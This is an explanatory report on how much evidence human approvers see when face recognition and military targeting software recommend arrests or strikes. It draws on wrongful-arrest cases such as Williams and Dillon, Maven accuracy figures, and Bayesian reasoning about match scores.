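# What human approvers see of the evidence behind automated recommendations to use force

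## How an automated recommendation reaches the person who must approve force

Police departments and armed forces use software to propose whom to arrest, where to search and what to strike. A face recognition system can compare a still from a shop camera with millions of driving-licence photographs and return the closest matches. A targeting system can scan satellite images and mark an object as a probable tank. A force recommendation is any machine output, like these, that proposes arresting, searching or attacking a particular person or place. The approver is the person who must consent before anyone acts on it.

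Officials point to the human approver when they defend these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Guidance that the US Department of Justice wrote with the Department of Homeland Security takes a similar position on police use of face searches. A search result may serve as an investigative lead, but it may not be the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant.

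The protection offered by a rule requiring human approval depends on what approvers see when they decide. By then the evidence has been converted several times, and most of those conversions discard some information.

### From a camera still to a name

*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps of a face recognition search from the unusually detailed court file in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit over the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. Surveillance video of a theft yielded three stills with low pixel density. Such a still is called a probe image, the picture of an unknown person that the software tries to match. It leaves out the rest of the footage, including how the thief moved. An assessment rated the image quality as poor, but the search went ahead.

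Face recognition software then turns each image into a template, an abstract mathematical representation, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*). The comparison may leave out scars and tattoos that a human would notice. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the probe image was poor. The score is also not the probability that the two images show the same person, and this difference has large consequences when the software compares one face with millions.

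In the Williams case, the gallery (the database of known faces) held about 49 million images, too many for a person to read every score. According to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), an identification search generally has two settings: the number of top matches to return and the minimum score, or threshold, a face needs to appear. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses some true ones. People at later stages do not see the faces that either setting excludes.

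Two recognition engines ran the Williams search, and each returned 243 candidates. Robert Williams's expired licence photograph ranked ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but was not on that list, and neither photograph was on the other engine's list. These absences are contrary evidence, meaning information held somewhere in the system that counts against the recommendation. They did not clear him, since a poor probe image can also keep a true match off a list, but a careful detective would have wanted to know about them.

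An analyst then reviewed the candidates, found several facial features consistent with the probe, and chose Williams. His was the only one of the 486 entries to go forward, and its label changed from candidate to investigative lead. Some agencies add a written summary. Analysts at the Honolulu Police Department write a follow-up report for the assigned detective when the system turns up a viable candidate. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* provides that outside investigators receive a result only as a lead. That caveat alerts a detective to be careful but doesn't identify the weaknesses in the match. The detective doesn't see the rank, the other 485 entries or the second engine's failure to return Williams unless the report includes them. A detective who seeks a warrant then condenses the account again into an affidavit, the sworn statement on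 which a judge decides.

### From a satellite image to a target

Only the outline of the strike chain is public. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, but declined to publish its details because it is in operational use. The system takes in data from satellites and many other sources, more than 179 feeds according to the reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). Computer-vision models highlight images for intelligence analysts to review. The software then carries a request from the analysts to the people who choose targets, and from them to the firing unit.

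OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a small example from 2020 at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers had to confirm the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

A real campaign has more hands in it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out six steps, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

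1. A commander requests options for a given scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue the tasking orders.

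Much of the loss can happen at the second step. A picture becomes a location and a category, and an analyst's approval replaces any confidence figure the model produced. A planner who opens the entry weeks later may not see when the satellite took the image or what other interpretations the analysts considered, so old information looks the same as new. This apparently happened before the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Intelligence staff had missed that the building no longer belonged to the military base next door.

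### The approvers and what they need

A detective decides whether a lead is worth pursuing, and later whether it provides grounds for an arrest. A judge reads the affidavit and signs or refuses the warrant. In Joshi's outline of the military process, the lawyer advises and the commander decides, but both depend on the same file. The judge and the commander have the most authority and are the furthest removed from the raw data.

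All approvers could use the source material, such as the still beside the licence photograph or the satellite image with its date. DOJ advises investigators to go through the top candidates by hand before focusing on one, which they can do only if they are given the list. Approvers also need to know how often recommendations of the same sort turn out wrong under similar conditions. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers weigh false alerts, the system's recent record and their own workload. Besides accepting or rejecting a recommendation, they can modify it or ask someone else to verify it.

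Contrary evidence is useful only if the approver can see how old it is. An image of soldiers at a gate loses most of its value once a newer image shows a playground there. Some contrary evidence concerns the software itself. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives an example requirement that a decision aid notify the operator when a problem is beyond the aid's capability. In a face search, the software would warn the operator that the probe image is too poor to use.

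People cannot always tell when an image is too degraded to identify someone. Merino and colleagues showed 100 participants pairs of faces, one sharp and one degraded. When the degraded face had 10 pixels between the pupils, accuracy was 50.7%, about what guessing would give, but confidence was 77%. Giving approvers the original image does little good if they cannot interpret it.

Approvers also need time. Probasco reported in 2024 that army leaders hoped the Maven system would let units make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, and that the targeting cell she studied had roughly 20 people. If a cell that size split the thousand decisions evenly, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's attention.

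### Informed and nominal vetoes

An approver's power to refuse is an informed veto if the approver has enough evidence to tell sound recommendations from unsound ones, and a nominal veto if not. An approver who sees only a label has a nominal veto, however diligent he or she may be. For example, a commander might receive two nominations, both marked as enemy vehicles with high confidence, when one is a rocket launcher and the other is a bus. Because the commander sees the same information in both cases, any rule for refusing, even tossing a coin, gives the bus the same chance of refusal as the launcher. The commander needs further knowledge to distinguish them, such as a patrol report that a bus broke down at one of the two locations. Labels with several grades help a little, because the approver can treat the grades differently, but two cases within one grade remain indistinguishable.

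The approver refuses a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. If right and wrong recommendations carry identical labels and the approver knows nothing else about them, *h* and *f* are equal on average, whatever the approver does.

If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an approver who sees only the label and refuses 20 at random stops on average 2 wrong ones and 18 right ones. The share of wrong recommendations stopped (*h*) and the share of right ones stopped (*f*) are then both 20%. Of the 80 that go ahead, 8 are wrong, which is still one in ten. Refusing more at random would stop more errors, but it would stop right recommendations at the same rate. Suppose a second approver has evidence that exposes 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 90 right ones. That approver stops 8 wrong ones and about 4.5 right ones, catching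 four times as many errors as the first approver with fewer refusals. Only 2 of the 87 or 88 that go ahead are wrong.

These numbers are invented, and the false alarm rate is probably generous. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 people with no training for the task 12 pairs of faces each, without the algorithm's verdict. The pairs of different people were false matches by commercial algorithms. Reviewers rejected about 79% of the hardest false matches, those from the strictest security setting, which is close to the 8 in 10 of the example. They accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. At those rates, an approver of the 100 recommendations would stop about 8 wrong ones and 30 right ones. The 30 may be too high for ordinary work, because the study used the lowest-scoring true pairs, and because nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have inclined reviewers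 to refuse. But the study's images were much cleaner than surveillance stills.

In practice, approvers usually know the machine's recommendation, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An approver with this bias has the evidence but fails to use it, whereas someone with only a nominal veto has no evidence to overlook. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, uses an older description of the bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

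In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether scores attached to faces bias how people judge them. Each of 149 online participants compared a robber's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the robber than the one with 84, at an average of 4.21 out of 7 against 3.20. In this small test, the scores changed how similar the faces looked, but participants still accused the three candidates about equally often.

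A second approver adds less if the file includes the first verdict. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards the supposed earlier decision of a fictional super-recogniser, a person with exceptional skill at recognising faces. A judge who reads that an analyst has confirmed a match is in a similar position.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that a human's final sign-off is little more than window-dressing when AI agents, built on large language models, choose which battlefield data a commander sees. She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a man was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the accused man's alibi. The prosecutor, in good faith, charges an innocent man. Davidovic argues that the officer's selection of evidence explains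 the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. The example shows that a signature is no evidence of an informed veto, but it cannot show that software is a worse filter than human staff, because the officer is human and commanders have always worked from what their staff selected.

### Too little disclosure and too much

Approvers who see too little of the evidence cannot meaningfully veto a recommendation, and the way it is presented may even encourage them to stop examining it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that target-recommendation systems can let people offload the decision about who might live or die, and that the way a recommendation appears on screen may predispose them to accept it.

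Showing approvers everything creates problems of its own, starting with overload. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners made more false alarms and fewer correct identifications when given longer candidate lists, of up to 100 faces. The Williams lists had 243 faces each. Better algorithms do not solve this, because they fill the list with strangers who look more like the person sought.

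Additional facts can also mislead. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka attached biographies to the candidates at random instead of scores. Among participants who accused someone, 51% chose the man described as convicted of similar crimes, while 26% chose the man described as already in prison at the time. All the faces in this task were Black and most participants were White, so the result may partly reflect the difficulty of judging faces of another race. A longer file is better only if its contents bear on whether the recommendation is right.

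Disclosing evidence can also expose its source. A satellite image shows how much detail the satellite can capture, and a report quoted at length may identify the informant behind it. The Maven system can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, which Probasco considers a strength because it lets US commanders share information with allies at the proper classification level. The same restriction can hide information that casts doubt on a target, and an approver without the right clearance may never learn that it exists.

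## What a score or label tells an approver, and what it leaves out

Even an approver with every clearance may receive the machine's finding as a single figure. Before police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a face search had returned him as a "93% match". This was a similarity score, but it could easily be misread as a 93% chance that he was the man on the camera, or even that he was guilty. The chance that a match is correct also depends on other numbers, such as how many faces the system searched.

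### How a search ranks faces

Facial recognition software typically scores the probe image against every face in the gallery and sorts the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of this software, describes two ways of using the sorted scores in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). In identification, the software returns only candidates whose scores reach a threshold. In investigation, which police have traditionally used, it returns a fixed number of top candidates, however low their scores.

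A search that returns a fixed number of candidates will return them even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Everyone on the list is then innocent, but someone is still ranked first. In the Williams case, each engine returned 243 candidates, and almost all of them had to be wrong because there was only one thief.

Face recognition scores have no common scale. Some developers use a range from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of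 different people would score that high on NEC's scale.

Some developers also adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. In NIST's illustration, the adjustment raises the top candidate from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up from 6.626 to 5.026. The same two photographs can therefore receive different scores in different databases.

### From a score to a probability

To work out the chance that a candidate is the culprit, an approver needs two error measurements, both taken at the same threshold:

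- False match rate = pairs of different people scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people compared
- Hit rate = searches that return the right person at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are in the gallery

The approver also needs the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the cases examined before considering the machine's output. In a face search, it is the chance that any one person in the gallery is the culprit. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

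Odds that a candidate is the culprit = odds before the search × (hit rate ÷ false match rate)

Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million people with software whose false match rate is one in a million. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and if he is, the software has a 90% chance of finding him. The search's overall chance of success is therefore 45%. On average, it also returns about 10 innocent people (10 million × one in a million). That makes an average of 0.45 culprits among 10.45 candidates, so a given candidate has about a 4% chance of being the culprit.

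Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, the odds that a particular person in the gallery was the culprit were about one to 20 million. A match multiplies them by 900,000 (90% ÷ one in a million), which gives odds of 0.045 to 1, or a probability of about 4%.

If the false match rate is one in 100 million, the search returns 0.1 innocent people on average, and a candidate is the culprit about 82% of the time (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.1)). This system and one with a higher false match rate could both display "93% match" beside the name.

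The chance that a candidate is the culprit also depends on who else is on the list. The 82% is an average over all the candidates from many searches. When a search with that software returns exactly one candidate, the chance rises to about 89%. When it returns two with similar scores, the chance for each is about 47%. A detective who is given only one of those two names may believe the evidence is almost twice as strong as it is.

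Evidence from outside the search changes the base rate. If detectives already thought there was a one in five chance that a particular man was the culprit, and they compared only his photograph with the still, a match from even the weaker software would make it nearly certain that he was. This holds only if their suspicion wasn't based on his looks and no close relative of his could be the culprit. Siblings and twins can score far higher than strangers, and Grother puts identical twins at 0.7% of the US population.

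### What NIST's tests show

The best algorithms do very well on good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests, including a search of mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. ID Tech Wire reported that an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of people who were in the gallery, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold. It is measured per search, unlike the false match rate, which is measured per comparison.

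At those rates, the software would be reliable for police who had good photographs and a gallery that contained half of the people they searched for. Of 1,000 searches, about 499 would return the right person and fewer than one, on average, would return a stranger for someone not in the gallery. A stadium camera that scanned a million faces, 1,000 of them on a watchlist, would produce about 998 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The error rates are the same, but about half of the stadium alerts are wrong because so few of the people scanned are on the watchlist.

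The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

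NIST's own demographic test also shows differences between groups. It searches photographs of people from eight groups (men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe) against a gallery of about 350,000 people. For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. NIST sets the threshold so that the rate for East European women is 0.2%, which implies that about 40% of searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery returned someone else. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than about three times that of East European women.

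Age matters too. NIST also publishes results for one-to-one comparisons, in which the software compares just two photographs. NIST tested one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

These differences would change the results in the gallery example. If the better software's false match rate were 10 times higher for people who look like the culprit, the search would return an average of one innocent person instead of 0.1. The chance that a given candidate is the culprit would fall from 82% to 31%, and the score on the screen would stay the same. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives, but that does not help in an investigation that uses no threshold.

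Blur, poor exposure and a turned head mainly lower the hit rate, so the software misses more people who are in the gallery. Algorithms have become far more tolerant of these faults. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched for it with 10 algorithms, using other photographs of himself. Photographs of him in shadow, and even one in full profile, ranked the portrait first with a high score. But with one other photograph, the portrait ranked outside the top 50.

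Poor images can also produce false matches, though NIST's 2025 slides note that low quality may increase or reduce false positives depending on the algorithm. Grother's 2026 presentation shows that comparing an image of 32 by 24 pixels can give a high score to two different people, and he recommends keeping such images out of the software. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but the scores were too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved since then, but a detective who sees only "first of 243" cannot tell whether the score was that weak.

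Police images are often much worse than those in NIST's demographic test. The people NIST searched for had sat for visa-style photographs, with a dedicated camera, an attendant, good exposure and no glasses. The gallery photographs came from border crossings and were of medium quality. Critics have called NIST's benchmark images too ideal, and NIST accepts that it does not hold images with every kind of defect. It replies that large differences in false positives between groups appear even with good photographs. That is a fair answer about bias, but a detective still cannot apply a rate measured on visa photographs to a frame from a shop camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a separate evaluation that comes closer to police conditions, using video of people who are not cooperating with the camera.

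### How accurate target-recognition software is

There is much less public data on military software. The accuracy figure usually given for Maven is about 60%, which Military Times takes from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The same report put human analysts at 84%, and put the software below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* adds that the 60% came from tests, that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that the training data emphasised deserts. Military Times does not report how many images the test used, or whether the software and the analysts examined the same ones.

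Katrina Manson, whose book on the project appeared in 2026, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The 84% figure may come from a later stage or a single unit. Manson also said that comparing the software with people can mislead, because the software searches areas far too large for people to examine and is meant to pass its findings to a human for checking.

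Her account shows that accuracy can change quickly with the setting. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, accuracy fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Scores began to recover after the US collected new satellite images and vendors retrained the algorithms, but this took time. Since 2023 the military has gathered a large set of images of Chinese ships, but Manson says accuracy on ships is still lower than anyone would want. She gives no figure for ships and no overall figure to replace the 60%.

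Even a precise percentage may not give an approver the information they need. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports accuracy of about 80% one week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true of the same system, because accuracy can mean the share of real vehicles that the software finds or the share of its labels that are right.

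A commander who approves a strike needs to know what share of a program's labels are right, but the software's developers cannot state this without knowing how many vehicles are in the area. Suppose a program finds 80% of vehicles and mistakes 1% of other objects for vehicles. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects in an area are vehicles, it labels 800 vehicles correctly and 90 other objects wrongly, so 90% of its labels are right. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects are vehicles, it finds 8 and mislabels about 100 other objects, so only 7% of its labels are right. There is a similar question about what the checkers counted to get the error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people as suspected militants.

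Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. An army planning an offensive would want to know that figure, but it doesn't help an approver judge whether the object on the screen is a tank.

### Confidence figures and calibration

Some programs attach a confidence to each label, which sounds closer to what the approver needs. Confidence is useful as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with actual frequency:

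Correct recommendations at stated confidence *c* ÷ all recommendations at stated confidence *c* = *c*

If a program marks 200 objects as tanks at 90% confidence, about 180 of them should be tanks. Testers can check this only by finding out what the objects really were.

A program's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article, Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental Air Force program that looked for missiles. It performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, which was wrong for the task.

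An approver who trusted the 90% confidence score would expect 10 errors in 100 recommendations, but about 75 were wrong. The score stayed high when the sensor and angle changed, so the approver could have suspected the problem only by knowing which conditions the developers had trained and tested the program on.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores support an informed veto only when they vary with the chance of error. A program that scored every recommendation 90% and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would leave the approver with a nominal veto. Suppose instead that a calibrated program scores 50 recommendations at 95% and another 50 at 65%. On average, 2.5 of the first group and 17.5 of the second are wrong. An approver with time to check only 50 can examine 17.5 of the 20 errors by checking the second group, compared with 10 by choosing at random.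 If snow then makes half of the first group wrong while the scores stay the same, an approver who relies on the scores leaves 25 errors unchecked.

People may also respond to a score that carries no information, as Stewart and Kukucka's participants did. The scores in that experiment were random, so it cannot show whether participants would have decided better with accurate scores and a true error rate beside them. An approver's own certainty is not a reliable check on the machine either, because Merino and colleagues' participants were overconfident about very degraded faces.

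### The figures an approver would need

For a face match, an approver could interpret the score with the help of these figures:

- the size of the gallery and a realistic range for the chance that the culprit is in it;
- the false match rate at the candidate's own score, for images as poor as the probe and for people of similar age, sex and ethnic origin;
- the hit rate for images of that quality;
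- the number of other candidates and their scores.

Nobody knows the exact chance that the culprit is in the gallery, so the approver would have to try several values. In the example with the better software, lowering the assumed chance from 50% to 10% reduces the chance that a given candidate is the culprit from 82% to 47%. An honest report would give both results and explain the assumption behind each.

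For a target label, the most useful figure is the share of earlier labels of the same kind that were correct. It should come with the terrain, season, sensor and date of the test, and an estimate of how common such targets are in the area.

Vendors' headline figures don't show an approver how likely a match is to be wrong. IDEMIA's first place ranks it against other vendors, and its claim of more than 40% fewer errors on border photographs compares it with its own 2025 submission, so neither is an error rate. ID Tech Wire restated NEC's 0.15% miss rate as correctly identifying people 99.85% of the time, but that figure covers only people who were in the gallery. It doesn't measure how often the software returns a stranger when the culprit isn't in it.

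The headline may also describe software that the police department doesn't have. Vendors submit their newest algorithms to NIST, and Grother lists the continued use of old ones as a risk. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent, now part of Thales, gave his Lennon photographs a score of 2,521. About half of all pairs of strangers would score at least that high, though the number may look impressive in a detective's file.

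## Facial recognition matches used as leads, and the arrests that followed

Few detectives have those figures when they receive a face match. Many police departments rely instead on a rule, like the one in the Justice Department's guidance, that a match is only an investigative lead. If detectives always looked for other evidence before an arrest, a false match would waste some police time but do little harm to the wrongly matched person.

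### The lead-only rule

General Order 401.14 of the police department in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, defines facial recognition search results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". Clearview AI, which supplies face search software to police, also describes its platform as a source of leads.

The Jacksonville Beach order forbids relying on a match alone, but it doesn't specify what else is enough. It sets no minimum image quality and does not list what officers must tell a judge. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after the "93% match", criticise this gap in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group. They argue that an officer could reasonably think a photo line-up built around the match counts as the agency's own determination. A department might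 reply that no written order can list every check, and that a competent detective knows how to test an alibi.

When the rule fails, the same steps often recur. The search goes much as it did in the Williams case, and the detective receives one name without the rest of the list. A witness or officer then compares that person's photograph with the suspect and sees a resemblance, which a detective presents in an affidavit as a second piece of evidence.

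### Robert Dillon's arrest

Dillon's complaint covers all of these steps, but it gives only one side's account. Some allegations quote documents, such as the investigating officer's notes and the warrant application. His lawyers make others "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police answered a report that a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's had twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and attached two phone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer photographed the computer screen, which adds glare and loses detail that a copy of the video file would have kept. In the photographs, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

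Officer Scott O'Connell took over the case and circulated images to nearby agencies. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him a search result. O'Connell's notes describe it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. According to the lawyers, again on information and belief, Walters did not warn O'Connell that this was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the software had returned or what they had scored. The sheriff's office had access to a shared Florida database of more than 38.5 million images, which could easily have included a lookalike.

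O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. By Dillon's account, he denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell answering, "I'm convinced it's you." The lawyers allege that O'Connell left the call out of his investigation file.

In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer, so she had some basis for recognising him. But she had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything he said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs.

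O'Connell also asked for a search of licence-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. An analyst found no record of either in Duval County, where Jacksonville Beach is, from the day before the incident to the day after. This was evidence that Dillon had not been there, but not proof, because he could have avoided the cameras or travelled in another car. The strength of this evidence depends on how many visiting vehicles the cameras record. If they record 80%, for example, finding no record cuts the odds that he drove there in one of his own vehicles to a fifth of what they were.

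The manager's remark about a regular customer was probably stronger evidence, since few people regularly eat at a McDonald's 300 miles from home. O'Connell could have asked the restaurant for older footage of the regular or for the payment records for his order. The lawyers allege that he did neither, and that the investigation then stopped for six months.

On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application repeated the 93% figure and described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge would naturally read this as two separate identifications of one man.

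According to the complaint, the application left out the following:

- the licence-plate search;
- the manager's description of the suspect as a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home;
- Dillon's denial and his scar;
- the poor quality of the images;
- the department's own rule that a match is only a lead.

If this is correct, the judge had a nominal veto. Nothing in the application could have distinguished Dillon from a guilty man.

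A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in custody on a charge of luring a child. Prosecutors dropped the case about two months later. The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment beyond noting that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to proceed with a warrant request. That office therefore had the authority to stop the arrest, but the police did not say whether it had the evidence to do so.

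### Why a line-up after a search confirms little

In an ordinary investigation, police may suspect a man because, for example, he used a stolen card. They show a witness his photograph with those of five other people, called fillers. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness has no particular reason to choose him.

A face search can make a line-up unreliable, because the software picked the suspect out of millions for his resemblance to the culprit. Officers usually choose fillers, the other people in the line-up, who look like the suspect rather than the person on camera. If the search was wrong, the real culprit isn't in the line-up, and the innocent suspect is likely to be the closest match. Detroit's former police chief, James White, conceded in 2023 that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint it in this way.

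Some invented rates show how much this could matter. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in the line-up. The witness picks an innocent suspect 6% of the time if police found him by ordinary means, but 40% of the time if face-search software chose him because he looks like the culprit. Being picked then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by 10 (60 ÷ 6) in the ordinary case, but by only 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) after a face search. If the suspect had a 30% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises that to 81% in the ordinary case and 39% after a face search.

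Dillon's lawyers argue that the manager's choice merely repeated the software's error. That is slightly too strong as a general claim, because a witness may remember features that the camera missed, and a witness who rejects the photograph gives police a good reason to doubt the lead. But a detective who treats the witness's choice as independent of the software's match will overestimate the strength of the evidence, especially if the witness sounds certain.

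An officer who compares the two photographs side by side also learns little from a resemblance, because the search almost guarantees one. Differences are more informative. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in April 2026, point out that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2019, had full tattoo sleeves that the suspect lacked. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

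### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. They had obtained the warrant using the facial recognition search result and a witness's choice from six photographs. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) describes the same sequence in the cases of Oliver and of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. The search in her case returned 73 candidates.

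Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. The settlement changed two police directives:

- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect. A face match alone doesn't satisfy this.
- Officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant solely on the basis of a face match and a line-up identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".

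If the alleged facts are true, these rules would have stopped Dillon's case at the line-up and again at the warrant. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes testing for independence by asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence if the algorithm's suggestion were removed. In Dillon's case, there would have been none. The test should not exclude evidence just because the search prompted detectives to look for it. Phone records that place a suspect at the scene, for example, should still count as independent, because an innocent lookalike would probably not have been there.

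### A lead passed on as a fact

Rules like Detroit's work only if the detective knows that a name came from a face search. In Kimberlee Williams's case, two of the three police departments that charged her apparently did not know this. After a woman made fraudulent withdrawals from banks in Maryland, a bank investigator posted her picture on CrimeDex, an online network for police and corporate investigators. Someone replied with Williams's name, and it remains unclear who ran the face search or what software they used.

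The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post report, describes what happened next. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that the reply had used facial recognition. About a week later, he told police in two other counties only that the woman "was recognized" as Williams from the Montgomery case. All three departments compared the photographs, saw a likeness and charged her. A court official who reviewed the cases separately would have seen three departments agree, although all three had started from the same facial recognition search. Montgomery County's detective knew about the search but did not mention it when he applied for charges.

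Two of the departments also cited Williams's old convictions for cheque fraud. The search had used arrest photographs, so anyone it returned was likely to have a police record, but the convictions may still have seemed to corroborate the match. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021. Police in Anne Arundel County, one of the three, say they independently corroborate outside tips before applying for charges. None of the police reports mentions any check on where Williams was at the time.

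### When the search answers a different question

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, after a facial recognition match. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), which relays an ABC News report, says Fargo's police chief at the time admitted that officers had misunderstood which image the software searched. They believed it had searched the banks' security footage, but it had searched only the photograph on a fake identity card that the thief used. He added that a person's picture on a fake card does not show that she used it.

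A perfect match to the card would therefore have identified whose picture was on it, not who stole the money. In Jacksonville, a correct match led to the arrest of an innocent man. A sex offender had sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from the man's Facebook page. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the sheriff's office ran them through the state database, identified the man in the pictures and arrested him.

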